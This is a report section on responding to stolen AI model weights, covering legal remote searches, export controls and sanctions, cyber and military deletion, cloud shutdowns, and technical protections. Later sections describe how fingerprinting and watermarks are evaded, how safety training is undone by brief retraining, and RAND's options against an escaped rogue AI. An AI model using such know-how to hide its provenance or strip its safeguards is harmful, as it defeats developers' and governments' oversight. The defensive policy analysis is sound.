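Renaming the files would be a smaller obstacle, because the FBI could search for hashes of pieces of the weights. This would find renamed copies but miss most derivatives. A terabyte of data is also difficult to hide on an ordinary computer. Encryption would hide stored weights from a hash search, but the holder normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an investigator inside the computer at that moment could find them.

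The law also fits stolen weights less well. Since December 2016, federal rules have let one judge approve remote searches of hacked computers in five or more court districts, which suited the Exchange and PlugX cases. A judge can also approve a remote search of a computer whose user has hidden its location with technology such as Tor. But these rules provide for seizing or copying information. Permanently deleting a file against its possessor's wishes, before any trial, would be a larger step than removing a hacker's tool from a victim's server. Neither rule gives the FBI authority over a computer abroad, so it would need the other government's help. Without that help, the remaining option is a military or intelligence operation.

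If the police know where the holder lives, an ordinary search is usually better than remote deletion, because officers can take the backup drives along with the computer and the holder gets no warning. Remote deletion would be more useful when a thief has temporarily stored the weights on a hacked company's server. The company would want them gone, and the FBI might be able to get in the same way the thief did. It would have to act before the thief moved the files, perhaps within a couple of hours.

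## Export controls, sanctions and cyber operations against a foreign holder

A government can act fastest while the weights are still on the developer's machines. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had announced three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

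Nobody had stolen the weights. Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5 but has stricter safeguards, and officials had heard of a way around those safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had uncovered only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. Some observers quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) thought the administration was punishing the company for refusing the Pentagon's contract terms. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its own models as dangerous.

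On 26 June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the order. Anthropic promised to give federal testers its most advanced models before release, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### The "is-informed" letter

Commerce usually controls exports by publishing rules that apply to everyone, but it can also privately notify a single company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce regularly sends such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it publishes a wider restriction. Commerce doesn't need a judge's permission to send one, which helps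 explain how the Anthropic order could take effect within hours.

Lawyers doubted this order was legal. Commerce relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, and on a rule about exports that could help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these powers against every foreigner.

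It was also unclear whether letting someone abroad use a hosted model counts as exporting it, since the user never receives the weights. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In June 2026, Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

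Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the possibility of distillation should not turn access to a model into an export. Commerce could argue that it does, because distillation lets users extract a model's abilities through its answers, so access amounts to handing over the technology. The article compares this to ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

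Legion LegalTech, a start-up with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that no export category covered access to hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, and no court settled the question.

The government would have a stronger legal basis for controlling the weights themselves, because giving them to a foreigner probably counts as releasing technology, according to Harvard Law Review. The Commerce Department could probably forbid a developer to move a dangerous model's weights abroad, or forbid an American cloud company to pass on stolen weights that a foreign customer had stored with it.

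However, these letters work only if the recipient is willing to obey. Anthropic had offices, customers and a planned stock-market listing to protect. A thief is already breaking the law, and officials may not know who or where the thief is. Ordering the developer to switch off its hosted model after a theft wouldn't affect the stolen copy, but it would stop hospitals and software companies from using the model to find weaknesses in their own systems.

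### Export controls on the weights themselves

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department published a rule that covered model weights directly. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) describes it as a framework for the worldwide spread of both AI models and large groups of advanced chips. The rule created a control category for the weights of private models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Exporting them would generally have required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. Open-weight models were exempt.

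Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, the Trump administration said the rule "stifled American innovation" and announced it was withdrawing it for that reason, so companies never had to apply for licences under the new category.

Harvard Law Review calls the rule rescinded, while Mayer Brown refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, the United States does not appear to be enforcing any published category written for weights. Commerce can still send letters to individual companies, as it did in June 2026. It also tightened its rules on remote access to AI chips that November, but those changes mainly concern computing power.

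Reviving the weights category would give developers a reason to keep weights out of countries where they are easier to steal. It would also let prosecutors bring a charge that doesn't depend on proving a trade secret or an economic motive. Deliberately exporting controlled weights without a licence could bring up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for ordinary trade-secret theft. The charge might also cover an activist who posted the weights online, since the State Department made a similar argument about the Liberator gun plans.

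But making a transfer illegal doesn't undo it. Licensing depends on the exporter asking first, so that officials can refuse before anything leaves. If the export is a machine, officials keep some influence afterwards because the buyer may need spare parts and visits from the manufacturer's engineers. Model weights need neither, so if officials learn of the transfer a day later, they can start a prosecution, but the foreign holder can still run the model as well as a licensed recipient could.

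Export law becomes even weaker once someone posts the weights publicly, because the rules exclude software that is already widely available. A later downloader might rely on this exclusion, though a court could refuse to apply it to files the owner never chose to publish.

### Blacklists and sanctions

When a foreign company already has the weights, the government can try to make them expensive to use. Commerce can put the company on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that recent additions need a licence for everything the export rules cover, and that Commerce will normally refuse it. Treasury sanctions go further, freezing a company's property in the United States and forbidding Americans to do business with it. Foreign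 banks often avoid sanctioned companies too, for fear of losing access to the dollar.

A blacklist can badly damage a company that depends on American suppliers. In December 2017, the American chipmaker Micron accused Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese company, of using its stolen designs. The Commerce Department blacklisted Jinhua almost 11 months later, in October 2018. American suppliers withdrew their engineers, and Jinhua's plans for mass production soon collapsed because it couldn't run its new factory without American equipment. In February 2024, a federal judge acquitted Jinhua of the related criminal charges. A listing doesn't require a conviction, so Commerce could act years before the verdict, but a listing can also ruin a company that a court later clears.

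A listing would have less effect on an AI company that already had its chips. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that DeepSeek runs its V4 model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. A listing would matter more to a company with large foreign sales, and hardly at all to an intelligence service.

In January 2023, the United States adopted a law aimed specifically at foreigners who steal important American trade secrets or knowingly profit from such thefts. The government first used it in February 2026, more than three years after Peter Williams began stealing hacking tools, against the Russian broker that had already bought them. The broker advertised that it sold only to Russian customers, so losing American ones probably did it little harm.

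Commerce can also take years to blacklist a company, even though it needs little proof. In November 2026, it listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspected of diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China. The investigation had begun in 2024, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Commerce cited a significant risk of diversion but didn't claim to have proved any. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own "no-sell" list in June 2025, 17 months before the government acted and a month after investigators asked for its sales records.

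### How the United States responded to distillation

The American response to distillation suggests how quickly the government might punish a large Chinese company for using stolen weights. Distillation doesn't copy a model's weights, but officials face many of the same decisions about evidence, trade and diplomacy.

| Date | Event | Approximate months since the first accusation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI says it has evidence that DeepSeek distilled its models | 0 |
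| February 2026 | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic report distillation attacks | 13 |
| April 2026 | The White House issues a memo, and the State Department protests to Beijing | 15 |
| September 2026 | The NSA, CISA and FBI publicly name six Chinese companies | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | No known penalty against any of the six for distillation | 22 |

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Chinese labs had exchanged 16 million messages with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In the White House memo of 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, promised to warn companies about attacks, help them coordinate, develop defences with them, and explore ways to hold the attackers accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusations "pure slander".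 Uren thought the measures would make some difference, but compared them with the ineffective steps Washington had taken during 20 years of Chinese intellectual-property theft.

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), recommended that American developers share information with each other, subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers, and watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage. These precautions are sensible, but they leave the victims to protect themselves and would not help against a stolen copy.

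The advisory also contains evidence that the April memo did not stop distillation. It accuses the Chinese company Moonshot AI of extracting significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, after the memo.

Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, the United States had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still calling for such blacklisting in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. No penalty appears to have followed by early December, ten months after the three companies complained and 22 months after OpenAI's first accusation.

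Congress has not moved faster. Hansen also urged it to pass House bill 8283, which targets foreign companies that distil American models. The bill will expire if it does not pass before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Bills on chip exports have got further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three were cleared in early December to join the annual defence bill.

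Diplomacy explains at least some of the delay. Reuters reported in June 2026 that a government committee had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List the year before, along with more than 100 other companies it considered security risks. The administration held back the listings to avoid worsening relations with Beijing, according to Global Times' summary of the Reuters report, *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). In a November 2025 trade deal with China, Washington also agreed to suspend for a year a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to listed companies' affiliates, according to Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*.

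The government might act faster on stolen weights than on distillation, because theft is plainly a crime, while distillation may only break a company's terms of use. The Fable order shows that Commerce can act within days. But China, unlike Anthropic, can retaliate by restricting exports of the rare-earth metals that American manufacturers need, as it did in 2025.

### Deleting files on a hostile server

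A government that can't persuade or punish a foreign holder can try to break into the holder's computers and delete the files. The best-documented attempt of this kind is Operation Glowing Symphony, which US Cyber Command launched against the terrorist group Islamic State in November 2016. It targeted the group's videos, magazines and other propaganda.

Cyber Command had set up a task force that spring. Members later told NPR that most of Islamic State's media operation depended on about ten core servers and accounts. The team sent a phishing email, got in when someone opened it, and gradually gained administrator access to more of the network. Some of the servers held ordinary customers' files, so the team had to convince its superiors that it could delete Islamic State's material without touching anything else.

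Diplomacy caused further delay. Some of the servers were in friendly countries, and the Washington Post reported in 2017 that American officials had argued for weeks over whether to warn those governments. The CIA, the State Department and the FBI wanted to warn them, fearing that a secret attack would damage cooperation. A government planning to delete stolen weights from a server in an allied country would face the same argument, although the local police could probably seize the server.

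The team deleted files, changed passwords and locked out the administrators, hitting most of its targets within hours of starting. But the New York Times reported in June 2017 that the first effects had been temporary, because Islamic State restored material or moved to new servers. The team therefore kept attacking. It also slowed downloads and broke connections in ways that looked like ordinary technical faults, to waste the time of the group's media staff.

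The commander of the first attack said that six months later, Islamic State's media operation was greatly diminished. The cyberattacks were only part of the cause, because the group was also losing territory, including the Iraqi city of Mosul. The damage didn't last, and in April 2018 European, American and Canadian authorities carried out another operation against the servers of Amaq, the group's news agency.

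Stolen weights would be harder to suppress in this way. Islamic State had to keep putting its propaganda online to reach an audience, which gave Cyber Command new targets. A foreign intelligence service could run a model on an isolated network and keep spare copies on disks. If a break-in that took months to prepare deleted the model, the service might need only half an hour to restore a terabyte from a fast portable drive.

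Instead of deleting the files, the attackers could secretly change some of the weights to make the model unreliable. The holder could discover this by checking the files against their original hashes, then restore a clean copy. Sabotaging equipment usually causes a longer delay. Stuxnet, a program that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's nuclear programme, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010, and Iran had to replace them.

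A cyber operation is more likely to succeed in the first hours, before the thief has moved the files from the server that received them. Acting that early is realistic only if an intelligence agency is already inside the thief's network. Dutch media reported in 2018 that Dutch intelligence had gained access to a Russian hacking group's computers in 2014 and later warned the Americans as the group attacked the State Department. An agency with similar access could detect a theft of weights as it happened and perhaps delete the thief's only copy. It would probably lose its access after the deletion, since the hackers would look for the intruder.

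### Military force and drastic global measures

A military strike can destroy the servers that hold a stolen model, but not copies kept elsewhere. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas was using for cyberattacks. The strike could stop people from working there, but it could not delete files they had already stored in other places.

RAND researcher Michael Vermeer considered three far more drastic measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), for use against an AI that had escaped human control and spread to computers around the world. The first was to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics over a wide area. The second was to shut down the global internet. The third was to release specialised software that would hunt the AI or compete with it for computing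 power.

Vermeer found none of them dependable. The pulses and the internet shutdown would cause enormous collateral damage, and governments might not be able to make either work on the necessary scale. The specialised software would need considerable development and might create new dangers.

These options set an upper limit on the harm a government might accept to suppress a stolen model, and even then it couldn't be sure of success. A copy on a hard drive in a drawer would survive an internet shutdown and might well survive an electromagnetic pulse. Hospitals, power companies and banks would suffer most of the damage, while anyone with a spare copy could start the model again once they found working computers.

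### When the holder has nuclear weapons

A strike on a data centre in China or Russia could start a war between nuclear powers. A cyber operation is less provocative, but the other side may misread it. If the weights are on a military or intelligence network, defenders who find American intruders might not know whether they came to delete a model or prepare for a wider attack. James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher, warned in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that this danger is greatest when the same systems support both conventional and nuclear forces.

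Governments have usually responded to cyber operations with restraint. After Russian spies entered American government networks through SolarWinds software in 2020, the United States imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. This suggests that a small operation against one server would probably not lead to war. But governments have little experience with attacks on something a rival considers vital to its military power, which might include a leading AI model.

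In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rival powers to sabotage each other's most threatening AI projects, and argue that fear of sabotage could discourage them from seeking dominance. Their argument applies better to models in training than to stolen ones. A large training project needs a huge data centre for months, so an attack on the site can delay it, but a finished model may already be on several disks in different cities.

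The United States would therefore risk war for a temporary gain. If Amodei is right that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, destroying every stolen copy would usually deny China less than a year's advantage. A president might accept that risk if the model were about to be used in a devastating attack, but would be unlikely to do so just to protect a company's lead.

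## Stopping a stolen copy from running

Someone who keeps the stolen files out of reach of police and foreign hackers still needs chips to run them. Governments can try to limit access to chips by having cloud companies cut off customers who run a stolen model, or by restricting chip sales. Developers can also make a copied file harder to use, but they have to do this before the theft.

### How many chips a copy needs

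The chips running a model need enough memory to hold all its weights. One trillion weights take up 1,000 gigabytes at eight bits each. Storing each weight in four bits halves this, usually with only a small loss of ability.

The table shows how many Nvidia chips are needed to hold such a model. The H200 dates from 2024, and the newer B300 has about twice the memory. In 2025 smaller cloud companies typically charged $3 to $4 an hour for an H200, and the table uses $4.

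| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | H200s (141 gigabytes each) | B300s (288 gigabytes each) | Cost of renting the H200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 gigabytes | 8 | 4 | $32 an hour |
| 4 | 500 gigabytes | 4 | 2 | $16 an hour |

These are minimums, because the chips also need memory for the text the model is processing. For Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, the developer recommends 16 H200s to run the 8-bit version with very long inputs. Even that would cost only $64 an hour, or about $46,000 a month, which a successful ransomware gang could afford.

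Heavier compression lowers the hardware requirement further. Unsloth's 131-gigabyte version of R1 used about 1.6 bits per weight. At that rate a trillion weights would fit on two H200s, though the model would lose more of its ability. Someone willing to accept slower output can also run the model without data-centre chips. In March 2025 Apple began selling a desktop computer with up to 512 gigabytes of memory for about $9,500. Two of them can hold a trillion weights at four bits and generate text fast enough for one user to read along.

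The holder can also use the stolen model to train a smaller one. DeepSeek published six smaller models trained on R1's answers, and some of them run on an ordinary laptop. The smaller models are less capable than R1, so a holder who wanted the stolen model for its rarest abilities might lose them.

A holder needs more chips to use the model on a large scale. Someone looking for flaws in one company's software may need only one server. Attacking thousands of companies at once, or selling access to thousands of customers, could take hundreds of chips, which are harder to get and to hide. Limits on computing power are therefore better at restricting the scale of use than at preventing use altogether.

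### Shutting down a copy on rented chips

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is a report on how to respond when an AI model in use turns out to be dangerous. Most of its measures work only on hosted models. For stolen and open-weight models, it relies on cloud companies, which can identify the customer running the model and switch off the machines. According to the report, most AI models in large-scale use run on these companies' chips.

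Before any theft, cloud companies would check the identity of customers who rent a large number of chips and report how much computing power each customer uses, which they already record for billing. Police would also set up a direct line to each company. After an attack, investigators would trace it to a cloud company, which would look up who had rented the machines, try to identify the model running on them, and shut it down.

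O'Brien and colleagues gave the example of checking new customers who rent more than 1,000 chips for three months. Renting that many would cost more than $8.6 million at $4 an hour per chip, but one copy of a trillion-weight model needs only eight chips. A threshold low enough to catch that copy would also cover many start-ups and university laboratories. Checking all of them is possible, since banks check every customer, but it would make renting a server slower and more expensive.

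Identity checks also fail when someone uses another customer's account. Criminals have long broken into other people's cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense, and they could run a stolen model the same way. The cloud company's records would then lead investigators to the account's owner, who is also a victim.

A cloud company can suspend an account within minutes of deciding to do it. Tracing the attack would probably take much longer, and O'Brien and colleagues expected it to need further technical work. After a suspension, a holder with a spare copy can start again at another cloud company. Uploading a terabyte there can take only minutes, so the length of the interruption depends mostly on how long it takes to open a new account. Cloud companies would therefore need to warn each other about the customer as well as the model.

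### Which customer checks are compulsory

The United States has no general rule requiring cloud companies to check who is renting their AI chips or whether those customers are running a stolen model. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. It does not appear to have adopted the proposal. The proposed reporting requirement came from Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked.

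California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train the largest models, and to be able to shut down those customers' models promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

The nearest thing to a compulsory check is a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Before then, American export rules did not stop a foreign data centre from renting chips to a company that was not allowed to buy them, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas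 data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns their customers.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). That is roughly 760 H200 chips, at about 15,800 units each. One copy of a trillion-weight model needs eight chips, about 1% of the threshold. The rule adds up the chips a customer uses across linked data centres, so a company can't avoid it just by spreading its work among them. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power have until mid-February 2027 to obtain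 a licence.

The rule should make it harder for a Chinese AI company to serve millions of users from rented American chips, whether its model is stolen or its own. But the company could still test a stolen model, study it or use it privately while staying well below the threshold. The rule also applies only to customers based in countries that the United States has embargoed, so it does not cover a European criminal renting chips in Europe.

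In January 2026 the US House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department extend export controls to remote use of American technology if that use could seriously threaten national security, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, was still campaigning for the bill in late June and wanted compulsory customer checks. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced on 26 June, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse but not require them to, according to the news agency IANS in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Voluntary reporting would work best at companies that already take the problem seriously.

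### Controls on chip sales

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that sales to companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever the buyer's office is, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. The November rule added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on. Companies with American parents are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

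Export controls on AI chips were designed mainly to slow the training of new models, which can take tens of thousands of chips. They are much less useful for stopping someone from running a finished model. To stay within earlier limits, Nvidia made a slower chip for China, the H20, but gave it 96 gigabytes of memory. Two ordinary servers with eight H20s each can hold a model with a trillion weights stored at eight bits each. Nvidia legally sold hundreds of thousands of H20s in China before the US government restricted them in April 2025, and Chinese companies also make AI chips.

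The US government has also loosened some of the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in January 2026, allowed officials to approve some sales of chips such as the H200 to China case by case. Buyers must screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. Buyers who rent out the chips must not transfer models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. These conditions cover who uses the chips and where newly trained models go, so an approved company that loaded stolen weights onto the chips would not obviously violate them.

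These rules are hard to enforce because officials can't easily tell where a chip has gone after its sale. One proposal is to have each chip prove its location. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow this down to a country or region. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner without moving the chip or extracting its key.

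In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks for exported AI chips, but it does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists three unsolved problems in this area: verifying where chips are, verifying what they are computing, and making them resistant to tampering.

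Even reliable location checks would act too slowly to help after a theft. Over several years, they can keep new chips from reaching a smuggler, but they can't take away the chips a holder already has. A chip's location also doesn't show whether the model running on it is stolen.

### Recognising a stolen model

To suspend the right account, a cloud company has to recognise the stolen model. Hashes can identify only exact copies, and most holders will compress or retrain the weights. A fingerprint, a test that identifies a model from its weights or its answers, can still work after such changes.

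Weight-based fingerprints rely on the random numbers from which training starts. Two models trained separately start from different numbers, and the finished weights keep traces of them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared all 210 possible pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The tests still worked after a great deal of further training. A modified version also recognised models whose architecture had changed, and even parts of one model reused in another.

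These tests require access to the weights, which a cloud company may have but an outside investigator usually won't. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' answers. It gives two models the same prompts and checks whether they choose the same next word fragment more often than unrelated models do. On more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80 to 90% of the models that were derived from the one in question. A match might justify an investigation, but it would be a poor basis for shutting down a hospital's server without further checks.

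False alarms become a bigger problem when stolen models are rare. Suppose a cloud company tests 10,000 of its customers' models, of which five are stolen. If the test flags 90% of the stolen models and 1% of the rest, the company will get about 100 false alarms and four or five correct alarms.

A more recent test has a much lower false-alarm rate. Language models tend to memorize text from late in their training slightly better than text from the beginning. A developer that trained on its data in a random order and recorded the order can check whether a suspect model shows the matching pattern of memorization. Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025) tried this on more than 40 retrained versions of open-weight models. In all but six cases, a match as strong as the one they found would occur by chance less than about once in 100 million tries. The cloud company in the example could then expect no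 false alarms. But the test requires the probabilities the model assigns to different words, and whoever holds the model is unlikely to provide them.

Recognising one stolen model is easier than mapping the ancestry of every model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) estimates that charting the relationships among Hugging Face's models would take millions of comparisons. Searching for one stolen model takes only one comparison per candidate. However, the paper warns that existing methods don't handle merged models well and that stronger tests would be needed if someone tried to hide a model's origin.

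Some developers could instead train a model, before any theft, to give a secret response, such as a meaningless phrase, only after a particular prompt. An investigator could then recognise the model by sending that prompt. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 of these prompt-response pairs into a model with eight billion weights without noticeably reducing its ability, and the pairs survived ordinary further training. Later that year, however, Nasery and other researchers took the role of a dishonest host and got around all ten recent fingerprinting methods they tested while keeping the models useful.

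### Watermarks that show which copy leaked

A developer can also put a slightly different mark in each copy it makes, for example by adding a small pattern of changes across billions of weights. If the model later appears online, the mark can show which cloud partner, office or server it came from. This would have been useful to Meta in 2023, when LLaMA leaked after Meta had given it to many researchers, and Meta did not publicly identify the source.

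The mark shows where the copy came from but doesn't show who has it now. It also has to survive any changes the holder makes to the weights. Casper and colleagues report that compressing a model, training it further, merging it with another or removing some of its weights can make current watermarks in its text undetectable. Some marks in the weights are more durable, but distillation or a combination of changes can still remove them. Someone who obtains two differently marked copies can also compare them to locate the marks.

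Watermarks that depend on the software that chooses the model's words are even weaker, because that software is separate from the weights and whoever holds the stolen copy can run the model without it.

### What a cloud company can see when the work is encrypted

A cloud company controls the ordinary servers it rents out and could in principle inspect customers' files on them. Many promise not to, because their customers include banks, hospitals and rival technology firms.

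Encrypted weights normally become readable when a server loads them, but confidential computing hides them even then. The processor encrypts the memory it uses and keeps the key inside the chip, so the server's owner can't normally read what the customer is running. Nvidia has offered this on its data-centre chips since the H100. The same feature that stops a cloud company's employees from reading patients' records would hide a stolen model equally well.

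The cloud company can still see who pays, how many chips the account uses and for how long, and how much data enters and leaves. It may be able to tell whether the account is running a model or training one, since chips that are training together usually exchange much more data. None of this reliably distinguishes a stolen model from an open-weight model of similar size. For example, an ordinary business running Kimi K2 would typically upload one terabyte and then use eight chips steadily for weeks.

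Confidential computing could also let a cloud company check whether a model is stolen without exposing the model. The chip can issue a signed statement of which software it has loaded, so the company could require software that compares the weights with fingerprints of known stolen models and reports only whether they match. This would need agreement among developers, chipmakers and cloud companies, and someone with a stolen copy would probably move to a company that did not require the check.

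If police trace an attack to the server by other means, the cloud company can close the account or turn off the machine even if encryption hides what is on it.

### Encrypting the weights before a theft

Developers can use the same technology to keep a thief from running a copied file. They store the weights only in encrypted form and keep the key on a separate system. When a server needs to run the model, its processor sends the key system a signed statement identifying the server's hardware and software. The key system checks both against an approved list and sends the key only if they match. The processor then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

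Someone who copied the encrypted file from a disk, a backup or a cloud storage account would get a terabyte of meaningless data. Even a government could not guess a modern 256-bit key. The file therefore stays protected as long as the key stays secret, even if many copies exist or one is posted publicly, which no measure begun after the theft can achieve.

Confidential computing slows a model only modestly. In 2024, researchers at Phala, a company that sells confidential computing services, measured a slowdown on Nvidia's H100 of less than 7% for most typical requests to language models and close to zero for the largest models they tested. The developer also has to rebuild its systems around the approved list, keep that list up to date and make sure a failure of the key system does not take its product offline. Encryption is most awkward for researchers, who often need to examine and change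 the weights directly.

The lock can fail in several ways. An insider who can approve software could approve a program that copies the decrypted weights. A flaw in the approved software could let an outsider copy them too. A thief who obtained both the key and the file would need neither an insider nor a flaw. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of widely used Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. Nvidia's system relies partly on those processors. The lock is therefore better suited to stopping a remote hacker than a government that controls the building housing the server.

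A stronger form of encryption would let the chip calculate with the weights without decrypting them. Casper and colleagues report that current systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, and a model with a trillion weights would be at least 10,000 times larger. Methods for locking a model to particular chips are more developed, but the researchers expect them to be useful only in specialised settings because they need secure hardware that many users don't have. They may suit a developer that runs its model in a few data centres.

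A developer can also give an outside partner most of a model's weights and keep the rest on its own machines, so that a thief who robbed the partner would get an incomplete model. However, Casper and colleagues note that attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part when it is small, and nobody knows how much of a large model a developer would have to hold back to prevent this. Sending data between the partner and the developer for every word fragment also slows the model down.

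### Models that resist harmful retraining

Even if a thief gets usable weights, the developer might have made the model hard to misuse beforehand. Ordinary safety training does not achieve this. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have repeatedly reversed it within dozens of steps of retraining, where each step adjusts the weights slightly after the model processes a small batch of examples.

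Researchers have developed methods meant to help a model withstand further training on harmful examples. They often report that a model resisted thousands or tens of thousands of these examples, but when other teams attacked the same kinds of model, the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps. The methods that held out longer tended to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so finding suitable training material may be the harder part for an attacker.

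Removing dangerous material from the training data works better for some subjects, because the model never learns it. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), several of the same researchers filtered out text relevant to biological weapons. The resulting models, with about seven billion weights each, resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

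Filtering a model's training data also leaves gaps. A model that has never learned about a pathogen can still answer questions about it if the user gives it a textbook or connects it to a search engine. Filtering also did not work when OpenAI tried a version of it for its open-weight gpt-oss models. It suits biology better than hacking, because a model needs much the same knowledge to repair a software flaw as to exploit it.

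Developers of private models have a further reason not to remove such knowledge. Anthropic gives vetted organisations access to Claude Mythos because it is good at finding software flaws. A version that could not find them would be less dangerous if stolen, but of little use to those organisations. Developers therefore often want to keep the dangerous ability in the models from which governments would most like it removed.

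Even developers who publish their weights rarely report using these methods. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language models released in 2025. The documentation for six mentioned some filtering or selection of training data for safety, but none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Some developers may have done so without reporting it.

### Who can still run a copy

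While only one thief has the weights, encrypting them before the theft offers the best protection, since it can stop a spy or dishonest employee who has the file but not the key. If the weights are usable, a thief who rents chips in their own name from a company that checks its customers runs a real risk of being found after an attack. A state or large company with its own data centre runs almost no risk, because it needs only one or two of its thousands of servers.

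If a private group has the stolen model, cloud companies can cut off the members they know about and make the others pay more for less reliable chips. Members with their own servers can keep running the model and may let the rest use it over the internet. The group then depends on fewer machines, so police have fewer places to search. But if those machines are in a country that won't cooperate, cutting off the members' cloud accounts achieves little.

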